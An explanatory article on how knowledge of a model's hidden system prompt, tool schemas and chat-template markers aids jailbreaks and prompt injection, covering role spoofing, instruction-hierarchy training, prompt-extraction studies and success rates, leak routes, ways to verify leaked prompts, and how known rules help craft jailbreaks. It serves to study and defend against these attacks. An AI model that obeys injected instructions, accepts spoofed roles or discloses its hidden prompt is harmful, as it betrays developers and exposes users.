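# How knowledge of a model's hidden prompt and tool-call format helps jailbreaks and prompt injection

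## What the model reads: instructions, tool definitions and message markers

A large language model takes in text and produces text. A company that builds a product on one, such as a customer-service chatbot or a code-editing assistant, writes text that the model receives before anything the user types. Users normally do not see this hidden prompt, which consists mainly of a system prompt and tool definitions. The system prompt contains instructions for the model's behavior, and the tool definitions describe the outside software it can use and how to use it. Markers show where one speaker's text ends and the next one's begins.

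People attack such products in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Either way, the attacker needs the model to follow their text over the hidden prompt, so knowing what the hidden prompt contains and how the product formats it may help. How much it helps depends on exactly what the attacker knows. Following one harmless request through a product makes this easier to see.

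### One question on its way through

Suppose a weather app runs on a language model, and a user types "What is the weather in Oslo?" The model's training ended months ago, so its training data doesn't include the current weather, and the developer has given it a tool to look it up.

The developer has also written a system prompt, which for this app might be just two sentences: "You answer questions about the weather. Use the tool for current conditions." The tool schema is the machine-readable definition of the tool. Developers usually write it in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, called keys, and their values. The schema below follows the weather example in *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers.

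```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for one place.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country"
      },
      "units": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["location", "units"],
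    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

| Key | What it does |
|---|---|
| `type` | At the top, declares the kind of tool (here a function); further down, the kind of value, such as a string of text |
| `name` | Gives the name that the model writes when it calls the tool |
| `description` | Explains the tool or the input in plain English, which helps the model choose when to call it and what to fill in |
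| `parameters` | Holds the definition of all the inputs |
| `properties` | Lists the inputs one by one |
| `enum` | Lists the only values that an input may take |
| `required` | Names the inputs that the model must supply |
| `additionalProperties` | When false, rules out any input that the schema does not list |
| `strict` | When true, makes calls match the schema reliably; otherwise the match is best effort |

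Modular, a company whose software runs models, documents almost the same keys for Google's Gemma 4, so anyone who has seen one schema knows the general shape of many others. The names and the English text differ from product to product. That text can be long, since OpenAI advises developers to spell out the purpose of every function and parameter, and to explain in the system prompt when the model should and should not use each function.

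OpenAI's software turns the schema into text, in a syntax the company has trained its models on, and inserts that text into the system message, so the model reads its tool definitions the same way it reads everything else. Developers pay for this text by length, like any other input.

### Templates, tokens and the call itself

The chat template is the set of rules for joining the system prompt, the schema and the question into one piece of text. Each family of models has its own. OpenAI has published the template, called harmony, for its open-weight gpt-oss models (which anyone can download and run). Each harmony message consists of an opening marker, a short header naming the speaker's role, a marker that ends the header, the content, and a closing marker. The role can be system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool.

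In harmony, the system message holds housekeeping information, such as the model's identity, today's date, the amount of reasoning to do and any built-in tools. What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message, along with the developer's tool definitions, which the software rewrites from JSON into a more compact notation resembling the programming language TypeScript. For the Oslo question, the template produces a system message, a developer message with the two sentences and the definition of `get_weather`, and a user message with the question, followed by the opening of an assistant message for the model to continue.

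Before text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Each marker is a special token with its own reserved number. In harmony, the marker that opens a message is number 200006 and the one that closes it is 200007. Only the chat template should be able to produce special tokens. If a user types the characters programmers use to write a marker, the tokenizer splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives a different sequence of numbers than it would from a real marker.

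That gives the model a sound way to work out who wrote what. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) points out that a model need only find the most recent special token and read the role that follows it, which a network with just two layers could do. However, training does not guarantee that a model learns this rule. Guessing the speaker from style and layout works almost as well on ordinary conversations, which is why imitation markers can sometimes pass for real ones even though the tokenizer treats them as plain text.

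Harmony divides the model's output into three channels: `analysis` for its reasoning, `commentary` mostly for calls to the developer's tools, and `final` for what the user will see. In the Oslo example, the model might first write in `analysis` that it needs the weather tool. It then opens a message in `commentary`, addresses it to `functions.get_weather` in the header, writes the inputs as JSON and ends with a special token that signals a call. The software running the model stops generating text at that token.

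A developer who rents a model through OpenAI's programming interface sees none of these markers. The interface hands over the tool call in a tidier form:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Oslo, Norway\", \"units\": \"celsius\"}"
}
```

Here `type` marks the item as a call rather than an answer for the user, `call_id` is a label that will link the result to this call, `name` specifies the tool, and `arguments` contains the inputs. So far the model has only produced structured text, and no software has contacted a weather service. What happens next depends on the program that reads the text.

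That program, the parser, finds the call in the output. Before anything runs, the parser or the code around it ought to check that `get_weather` exists, that the location is text and that the units are among the two allowed. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined this step in eight coding agents, products in which a model reads and edits files and runs commands through tools. Some used the tool-calling interface of the model's provider, while others had their own parsers, which looked for tagged passages in the model's text. The researchers prefer the provider's interface because it can reject a call to a tool that the developer never offered, but they want the product to check as well. Their tests support this. At the time, Anthropic's interface did not compare the tool's name with the developer's list, whereas those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did. One agent with its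 own parser would run a file-writing tool even in read-only mode, when the tool should have been off. Even a careful parser cannot tell whether a well-formed call was prompted by the user's question or by a stranger's text, because the call looks the same either way.

The app now runs its own code, which asks a weather service about Oslo and gets back, say, 4 °C and rain. The app adds this result to the conversation as a new message in the tool role. It then sends the model the whole conversation again: the tool definitions, the question, the model's reasoning and call, and the result. The model reads all of it and writes, on the final channel, that it is 4 °C and raining in Oslo. If the model had written another call instead, the app would have repeated the process. A coding agent can go through this process many times in a single task.

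All of the harmony syntax is public. OpenAI publishes the markers, their token IDs and a free library that writes and parses them, because others need the format to run gpt-oss. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly in any other format. Companies that host them have to convert every request into harmony, and a mistake in the conversion will at the very least make function calling worse, according to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*. Parts of a closed model's format can be public too. Lee and colleagues took the layout of Claude's tool calls from a document that Anthropic had published.

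### One stream and several authors

By the time the model writes its answer about Oslo, its input contains text from at least the developer, the user and the weather service, all in a single sequence of tokens. The same happens on a larger scale in coding agents. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent keeps adding each tool's description, inputs and result to the context from which the model reasons next.

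A web form that passes a visitor's input to a database can use a parameterised query, which stops the database engine from ever treating the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. Inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'", and the markers are one more pattern that influences the prediction. David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can rule out SQL injection in databases, and should plan for the remaining risk.

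Model developers have tried to make up for the missing boundary through training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights, since a line in a search result could override the developer. It proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages first, user messages second and tool outputs last, so that they follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

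A model that ignored everything below the top level would be safe from injection but useless, so the researchers trained it to distinguish lower-ranking instructions that fit with the higher-ranking ones from those that clash. For instructions that fit, they took a request such as a twenty-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For instructions that clash, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old, this training improved resistance to prompt extraction (getting a model to disclose its hidden prompt) by 63% and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although it included no jailbreaks. The model also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests.

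OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, has a longer ladder. Root rules, which nobody can override, stand at the top. Below them come system instructions from OpenAI, then those of developers, then those of users, then guidelines that context alone can set aside. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority at all, and the model should treat any instruction in them as information. (So should it treat its own earlier messages, which harmony's documentation ranks one step above tools.)

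As an exception to this ranking, a higher-ranking source can delegate authority to a lower one, sometimes without saying so. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the conventions in the project's instruction file, which the agent reads through a tool. The *Model Spec* therefore tells the model to consider where the text came from, how risky the instruction is and whether the user would plausibly want it followed. This seems the only sensible policy for an agent that has to work in real projects. But it means the model must use judgement to decide whether to follow instructions in the lowest-ranking text, so an attacker's injected instruction is more likely to succeed if it resembles a normal part of the task.

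Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, gave GPT-5-Mini further training on conflicts between instructions, which raised its average score for respecting the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks. The exercises are very simple. A higher-ranking message sets a rule, such as to answer only yes or no, a lower-ranking one tries to get the model to break it, and a short script checks the reply. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that the score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 in conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 0.86 in those between system and developer. The model's chat answers also compared slightly less well with an older model's than they had before the training. The trained model still fails about one time in seventeen on average, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one failure.

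The hierarchy also makes it important for security that text is labelled correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn to trust the upper roles both from deliberate training and from ordinary chat logs, in which the assistant nearly always obeys the system message. As a result, the label on a piece of text determines much of its influence. A model that obeys users but ignores tool outputs is a good target for role spoofing, in which an attacker makes text from one source look as if it came from another.

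### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

Wallace and colleagues identify up to three parties in a typical product: the developer who builds it, the user, and outsiders whose text comes in through searches and other tools. Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in which of these parties is the attacker.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The victim might be a car dealer whose chatbot is talked into offering a car for a dollar, or the people who receive a phishing email that the model should have refused to write. In a prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider, and the victim is usually the user, who has asked for nothing improper. Wallace and colleagues describe an email assistant that reads a stranger's message and then forwards the whole inbox to the stranger. David C describes a recruiter who has a model score applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to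 approve it. The weather app has less to steal, but an outsider could attack it in the same way, through the data the weather service sends back.

Not all writers distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection by who the attacker is. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who named prompt injection in 2022, defines it as an attack on an application that joins a trusted prompt to untrusted input, and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety training. By that definition the bargain hunter at the car dealer's is injecting, and Wallace and colleagues likewise call it direct prompt injection when the user does it. Sorting by attacker is more useful for understanding what an attacker gains from knowing the hidden prompt. The bargain hunter, like any other jailbreaker, wants to get past rules that somebody else has set, and can try one message after another and watch the replies. An outsider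 who plants text in a web page usually cannot watch the victim's session, and so has to know in advance which tools the model will have. The easiest way to learn this is to install the same product, as Xie and colleagues assume attackers of coding agents will do.

Researchers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate means little unless the goal is known. Even then it can mislead, because a model may fail or refuse a task for reasons unrelated to the attack. Edelman and colleagues account for this by also having the user make the same requests openly. On office tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the tasks they planted in tool results disguised as user messages, and 49.8% of the same tasks when the user asked for them. The disguised requests therefore worked about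 96% as well as real ones, even though the attack success rate was below half. The test favoured the attacker, who could insert any text without the tool filtering it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The hidden prompt and the format around it contain four sorts of thing that an attacker might learn.

| Kind of knowledge | In the weather app | Why an attacker might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The instruction to answer questions about the weather | Someone who knows the exact wording of a rule can look for a request that the rule does not cover or that seems to satisfy it. |
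| Tool names and parameters | `get_weather`, with its `location` and `units` | An injected instruction can ask for an action that the product is really able to carry out, in terms that match its tools. |
| Message markers | The tokens that open and close each message, and the role names | Text that imitates them may get the model to treat an outsider's words as the user's. |
| Secrets | An access key for the weather service, if the developer was careless enough to put it in the prompt | The key works directly against the weather service, with no need to fool the model any further. |

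Prompts sometimes contain secrets. Wallace and colleagues write that a system message may include passwords, business logic and safety instructions, and that knowing the prompt can help with other attacks. Xie and colleagues studied this second point in six popular coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot. They first tried to recover the system prompts and tool descriptions, then used what they had learned to tailor a prompt injection to each agent. They got all six to run commands of their choosing.

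## How hidden prompts become known

Xie and colleagues set out to recover hidden prompts, but an attacker can often skip that work because someone has already made the text public. The developer may have published it or released code that contains it. Other users may have got the model to repeat it and posted the result. Less often, a bug in the application discloses the text, or a company that passes requests to the model keeps a copy. These routes expose different parts of the hidden prompt, and some are much more reliable than others.

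### Publication by the developer

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude chat apps since August 2024, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Each model now has its own page with dated versions of its prompt. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is the Indonesian edition of one such page, though the prompts on it are in English. The newest prompt, dated 9 November 2026, has rules on weapons, malware, children's medicines, elections and the tone of replies, but no tool schema. In it, Anthropic also lists six kinds of automatic reminder it may insert into a conversation, and warns the model that users can add tagged text that claims to come from Anthropic.

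The published prompt is also not everything Claude receives. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index to these pages, explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use versions it does not publish.

In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's published prompts. The prompt for the Fable 5 model included rules for when Claude could use a tool to end an abusive conversation. The prompt for the next release, Fable 5.1, no longer mentioned the tool, but when Willison asked about it, the model still described detailed rules for using it. According to the model, these rules were in one of several blocks that follow the core prompt, and other blocks covered memory, web search and file creation,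 depending on which features were on. A model's description of its own input is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that unpublished versions exist. Someone who wants the names and parameters of Claude's tools therefore needs a source other than the published prompts. Willison also notes that Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code or the office agent Claude Cowork, two of the products that depend most on tools.

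Changes to the behavioural rules are easy to track because Willison keeps a public archive that checks for them daily and shows which words Anthropic added or removed. In September 2026 it showed a long new passage that forbids reproducing song lyrics, even when a user pastes in one line at a time. Anyone looking for gaps in such a rule can work from its exact wording.

xAI began publishing the prompts for its Grok chatbot in a public GitHub repository after two incidents in which, according to the Future of Life Institute, unauthorized changes to the prompt had distorted Grok's answers. In November 2025 the repository covered Grok 3 and Grok 4, the Grok bot on the social network X, a feature that explains posts there, and text that xAI adds before outside developers' requests. Tool schemas don't appear in that list or in xAI's one-line description of the repository.

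The prompts xAI publishes have not always matched the ones Grok used. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed prompt text that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison's collected notes, *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, note that the line had never appeared in xAI's public prompt repository, which the company updated by hand. In late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party tracker, listed the repository's last change as six months earlier. If the tracker was right, the public text had probably fallen behind the product again. That may be why Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems. The Future of Life Institute had found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

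Even a developer who writes a system prompt may not know everything the model receives. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without a system prompt, and got the correct answer. Training could not have taught the model that day's date, so OpenAI must have added it to the input. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so it had received both his prompt and OpenAI's hidden text.

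### Program code, released on purpose or by accident

A chat app's prompt normally stays on the company's servers, but a coding agent's system prompt and tool schemas often come with the program, which runs largely on the user's own computer. If the program is open source, anyone can read them.

OpenAI's Codex is open source, so anyone can read its instructions. In April 2026 Willison quoted a line from those for GPT-5.5, which told the model never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The French company Mistral also released its Vibe agent as open source in December 2025, with the main prompts in separate text files. In July 2026 xAI opened the code of its own agent, as Willison (2026) describes in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. Users had just discovered that the program could upload the entire directory in which they ran it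 to xAI's cloud storage, and Willison presumes that xAI released the code to win back trust.

Grok Build's 844,530 lines of code include the main system prompt, a second prompt for subagents (further instances of the model that handle parts of a task) and the code for the tools. Some of the tools are adapted from Codex and another open-source agent, OpenCode, so someone who has studied either of those agents already knows some of Grok Build's tools. The subagent prompt includes an instruction not to reveal its contents to the user, but xAI has now published the prompt in full.

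Claude Code is not open source, but Anthropic released its code by mistake on 31 March 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 2.1.88, distributed through npm, a public library of software packages, included a source map, which is a file that lets programmers trace compressed code back to the readable original. The map gave access to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the discovery first. Anthropic attributed the release to human error in packaging and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The company's package is no longer available, but users had duplicated a copy on GitHub more than 82,000 times by the time of the report.

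Those files contained the tool system and prompt text, including instructions for an "Undercover Mode" in which Claude contributes to public software projects without mentioning internal Anthropic information. The security company Straiker warned that attackers could now study how Claude Code condenses long sessions and plant instructions written to survive that process. This was a prediction, not a test result. The more immediate harm was to people looking for the leaked code. According to the security company Zscaler, criminals set up fake copies that installed malware.

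The system prompt was perhaps the least secret thing in those files. A program on a user's computer has to send its hidden prompt over the network to reach the model, and the user can record what leaves the machine. Willison had intercepted Claude Code's system prompt in October 2025, five months before the leak. The leak added more by exposing the software around the prompt, which controls what enters the model's context and what happens to its tool calls.

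### Getting the model to repeat its prompt

For a chat app whose code stays on a server, the usual method is to ask. A language model chooses each token of its reply on the basis of all the text before it. If *s* is the system prompt, *q* the user's question and *r* the reply, the probability of a whole reply is a product over its tokens:

$$P(r \mid s, q) = \prod_{t} P(r_t \mid s, q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

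The system prompt is part of the model's input at every step, since the model could not follow it otherwise, and copying text from the input is one of the easiest things for a language model to do. Only the model's training, and perhaps a filter on the output, prevents a user from getting the model to repeat the system prompt in its response. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, attribute the leaks to the same training that makes these models useful. Developers train them to do what a user asks, and a request to repeat some text looks much like any other request.

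Das and colleagues tested this with a framework called SPE-LLM. They took system prompts from three public collections: 1,250 short prompts for assistants in various fields, 254 short prompts that assign ChatGPT a role, and the first 200 of a set of 283,000 longer prompts. They gave these to five models and tried three styles of handwritten request on each. The attacker could only chat with the model and knew nothing about its prompt beforehand. An extraction counted as successful if the reply scored at least 0.9 on cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. Four of the five models date from before 2025, so most of the results describe older models. The table gives the success rate for whichever style of request worked best.

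| Model | Short assistant prompts | Short role prompts | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 99.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Falcon-3 (7 billion) | 95.2% | 85.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-2 (9 billion) | 87.8% | 83.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 67.5% | 40.9% | 80.0% |

Many of the successful attempts copied the hidden prompt exactly. On the role prompts, one style of request got the exact text and nothing else from Llama-3 in 87% of cases and from Falcon-3 in about 71%.

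In tests by Das and colleagues, longer prompts leaked least often from Falcon-3 and GPT-4 but most often from Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1, under all three styles of request. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that short prompts are more vulnerable than long ones on every model studied. The experiment also capped every reply at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, while commercial system prompts run to thousands of words. The effect of length on leaks of those prompts is still unknown.

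The researchers then added instructions telling the model not to disclose its prompt. The attacks' success rate fell to 0% on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 for all three collections. On Gemma-2 it stayed between about 65% and 75%, and Falcon-3 still disclosed 79% of the role prompts, hardly fewer than before. A defensive instruction is only more text in the system prompt, so its effect depends on how well the model has learned to put the developer ahead of the user. The 0% results also call for some caution because, for each model and collection, the paper reports exactly the same rate for all three styles of request, which would be a strange coincidence in separate tests. The attackers also never changed their requests in response to the defence, as real attackers would. A filter outside the model, which blocked any reply containing a long enough piece of the system prompt, did better on Gemma-2 and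 brought all but three of the 45 measured rates below 8%. It too was tested only on requests for a word-for-word copy.

Newer extraction attacks need less manual work. *Just Ask* (2026) describes a program that learns on its own which kinds of request get a given model to reveal its prompt. The paper also analyzes the content of 46 extracted prompts and treats extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack. Besides revealing its prompt in a chat reply, a model can write parts of it into the arguments of a tool call.

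Some companies do little to prevent this. After ChatGPT revealed the instructions for its new study mode on request, Willison remarked in July 2025 that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to try to stop it. OpenAI had already said publicly that the feature consisted of custom system instructions.

### Collections of leaked prompts

People who extract prompts tend to share them, so most attackers never have to extract them themselves. The best-known collection belongs to Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland. Kevin Schaul wrote about such prompts for the Washington Post in May 2026, in *See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this article*, according to *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) by RC Trust, a German research centre whose researcher Anna Neumann spoke to the newspaper. According to a Greek summary of the reporting, in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*,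 the prompts that Johnson extracted range from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot.

Most of the text concerns the chatbot's personality or the company's policies. One rule bars ChatGPT from using stock phrases such as "If you want", and under another, Grok has no restrictions on offensive or adult sexual content. The Claude prompt already banned reproducing song lyrics several months before Willison saw that Anthropic had added a long passage on lyrics to its published prompt. The earlier ban may have been in one of the blocks that Anthropic leaves out of the published version.

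Collected leaks often cover the tools as well, and reveal more about them than Anthropic's own pages do. The documentation of the archive, *System Prompts Leaks*, lists tool-usage rules among the contents of the prompts for GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Pro. In an online comparison of five chatbots' prompts, Anand found a list of tools and the syntax for calling them in the prompts of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, but not in Meta's. Three of the five prompts also contained rules against revealing their instructions.

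The archive is now large enough to study as a body of writing. Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine* draws on about 250 files from twelve labs, dating from 2024 to 2026, and finds that the longest prompts are about 200 times as long as the shortest. An attacker can look up a product in the archive in minutes, but it is harder to establish whether the entry is accurate and still current.

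### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Das and colleagues gave the models their prompts, so they could compare each reply with the original. They counted exact copies, replies that contained the whole prompt among other text, and word sequences shared by the reply and the prompt. An outsider testing a commercial product has no original to compare with. A language model that does not reveal its prompt, or has none, can still write something that reads like one, because the internet contains many examples it could have learned from.

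The usual test of whether an extracted prompt is real is to ask for it again in a different way, since a model should return the same words each time only if it is copying them. In July 2025, Willison tried several approaches on ChatGPT's study mode, got the same text every time and concluded that it was probably real. Earlier that month, in irthomasthomas's *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Willison had argued that different people using different tricks get the same prompts, that models are extremely good at repeating text they have just read, and that, to Willison's knowledge, no invented prompt had yet fooled people.

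*Just Ask* tested the first argument in a controlled experiment with known prompts, measuring how well repeated extractions agreed with one another and how close they came to the true text. The correlation between the two was 0.94, which is good evidence that agreement goes with accuracy when a model is trying to copy what it sees. The researchers had no true text for commercial products, and they acknowledge that their score then measures only agreement. They also found that nearly all of the 46 prompts they extracted were built on the same ideal of an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. The developers may well have all chosen that ideal, but a model inventing a prompt would also produce roughly the same thing.

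Several kinds of false prompt would pass the repetition test. One participant in the Hacker News discussion suggested that the real prompt might contain a decoy and an instruction to give it to anyone who asks. The model would then return the same wrong text every time. Willison replied that someone would eventually find the real instructions. That is plausible for a famous chatbot but less so for a small company's product that few people examine.

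A model with web search can also find another model's prompt and present it as its own. This may have happened with Grok 4 Heavy, the expensive version of Grok. It seemed at first to have special protection, because it declined to show its prompt and sometimes stopped partway through. Then a screenshot appeared in which it did produce a prompt. Willison first thought the apparent protection might be a display fault, and then that Grok 4 Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt on the web. He could not tell which explanation was right, because xAI did not show how the model had arrived at its answer.

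Recorded network traffic can also contain decoys. The Hacker News reports that the leaked code of Claude Code included a feature that adds fake tool definitions to requests, to spoil the data of competitors who train their own models on the product's output. Someone who recorded those requests could have copied definitions of tools that do not exist.

A model's confirmation that a leaked prompt is genuine is very weak evidence. A post on the website of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, called a leaked Claude prompt "almost certainly authentic" and cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confirmation that the uploaded document resembled its current prompt. The model could have agreed without recognising any of the text it had just been given.

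Better checks use evidence from outside the conversation. If the developer has published part of the text, a direct comparison may be enough. For example, the rule about goblins in the collected Codex prompt also appears in OpenAI's public code. Otherwise, an investigator can look for behaviour that the prompt would explain and that would be hard to guess. The published Fable 5.1 prompt includes an invented exchange about a birthday banner, in which Claude declines to draw Sonic the Hedgehog and offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent Claude the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl, which is strong evidence that the published text was in use.

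Several such clues support a text that a user named Tommy Hughes extracted as GPT-5's hidden prompt. The text gave the date, listed the model's three output channels and set "oververbosity", a term for the desired length of answers, to 3 on a scale of 10. Willison could not reproduce the extraction. But the same odd term appeared in older leaks from ChatGPT, and when Willison asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting without suggesting a number, it answered about 3 out of 10. The three channels also match those in OpenAI's published harmony format. These matches would be hard to explain if Hughes's text were an invention, but they don't prove that every line is correct.

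Researchers have begun to measure how closely an extracted prompt reproduces the original's behaviour as well as its wording. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) used 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in place of commercial chatbots. Besides comparing the wording, the researchers checked whether a model given the extracted prompt answered questions as it did with the original. They also measured how much the extracted text improved a later attack. These measures are useful because some attackers never ask for the prompt. They collect a product's ordinary answers and infer instructions that might have produced them. The inferred prompt can share few sentences with the original and still produce similar behaviour, which may be enough for an attacker who isn't looking for a loophole in the exact wording of a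 rule.

### Application bugs

Software faults can disclose a prompt without involving the model. Open WebUI is a program that organisations install to give their staff or customers a chat page for one or more models. An administrator can write a system prompt for each model, which ordinary users are not supposed to see. OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-2741* (July 2026) describes a fault that exposed these prompts. When a user logged in, the web page automatically requested the list of available models, and the server sent back each model's system prompt along with its name. The page did not display the prompts, but users could read them in the data their browser had received.

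The attacker needed an account but no special privileges. The advisory rates the fault as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10. It rates the loss of confidentiality as high, but the fault did not let the attacker change anything. All versions before 0.8.9 had the fault.

Text obtained this way is the stored original, so a model can't have invented it. No model took part in the exchange, so neither a defensive instruction nor better training would have helped. The remedy is ordinary web security. The advisory recommends that the server send regular users only the model's name and other harmless details.

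### Companies that carry the text

Many developers send requests through a router or marketplace, a service that passes each request to one of several model providers, often the cheapest. Every company along the way may be able to read the request. An application resends everything each time it calls the model, so a single request can contain the developer's complete hidden prompt.

From July to November 2026, HD Moore and a team at the security company Dragos investigated where such text ends up. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes how they sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, each containing bait: passwords, access keys and web addresses that no legitimate system would use. Each piece of bait was unique, so any attempt to use it showed that somebody had seen the prompt it came from.

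The bait surfaced in several places, and data from at least three AI providers had been exposed. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud service, tested some within hours, and went on to make tens of thousands of requests with them. Resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using standard logging features. Some providers appeared to ignore privacy settings or their own policies. Prompts sent to companies in the United States reached AI organisations in China, where one of the planted links turned up in a company's internal chat. Even a setting that promised no data retention did not reliably prevent this.

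The experiment did not test whether anyone collects system prompts. The bait was fake secrets, and the thieves went after keys they could use at once. A customer-service bot's prompt offers no such quick reward. But the resellers' logs would capture a system prompt as easily as a password, and a developer who had put a real access key in one would have run the risk that the experiment measured. The method also misses anyone who reads a prompt and does nothing with the bait, so the true number of readers could be higher. A router in the middle never receives text that a model company adds later, on its own servers, such as OpenAI's hidden instructions for GPT-5.

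## How known rules help someone write a jailbreak

A jailbreaker who has not seen a product's system prompt has to infer its rules from refusals, one attempt at a time. Reading the prompt saves that work and shows details that are hard to infer from refusals, such as exceptions and exact wording. Researchers have rarely measured how much those details raise the chance of success.

### What the text contains

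The weather app's system prompt tells the model to answer questions about the weather. A user who knows this and wants free help with a history essay can phrase the request as a weather question, perhaps about the Russian winter of 1812. Similarly, if an airline's chatbot may refund a ticket only when the customer is ill, a customer who knows about this exception can claim to be ill.

Long prompts can also contain conflicting instructions. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 leaked, reconstructed or published prompts from 62 companies. An automated search found 85 files that told the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them, and 15 that contained both safety rules and language about unrestricted content. The search checked only whether both kinds of phrase appeared somewhere in a file, so some of these may not be real conflicts.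 When a conflict is real, a jailbreaker can appeal to the more permissive instruction.

Most of the text in these prompts has little to do with safety. The software classified 58% of the words as instructions about tools and procedures, and 5.4% as safety policy. Of 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about tools and 56 were about harmful content. These figures are rough, since the software classified only 35 of 48 sample passages correctly.

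Patsakis and colleagues also compared five of Anthropic's published Claude prompts with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, of which 34.5% were safety policy. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, of which 8.9% were safety policy. That is roughly 1,100 words of safety policy in the published version and 1,800 in the leaked one, so someone interested only in Claude's safety rules can get more than half of that text from Anthropic's website.

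### Rules in the prompt and rules in training

A refusal can come from the model's training, the system prompt or a separate filter. Developers can run the same model through an API without the system prompt, so a rule that exists only in that prompt no longer applies. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its chat app's system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt.

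Reading a model's full prompt only partly reveals where a restriction comes from. If the model refuses something the prompt doesn't mention, the refusal must come from training or a filter, but if the prompt forbids it, training may forbid it too. Sometimes the prompt includes a direct clue. According to Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has extra safety measures for abilities that could be used for harm. Those measures presumably sit outside the shared model.

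Watching refusals is a poor way to tell these layers apart. The percentages in the title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) are three values for the share of refusals credited to a filter that actually came from that filter.

Rules that exist only in the prompt can also weaken over a long conversation. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared safety rules in the system prompt with a method that adjusts the model's internal activations at every token. The two worked about equally well when the attack came soon after the prompt. When enough harmless text came between the prompt and the attack, the model with the safety prompt did worse than one without it, while the activation method still worked. A jailbreaker who knows that a rule exists only in the prompt can therefore guess which restriction is likely to fail first.

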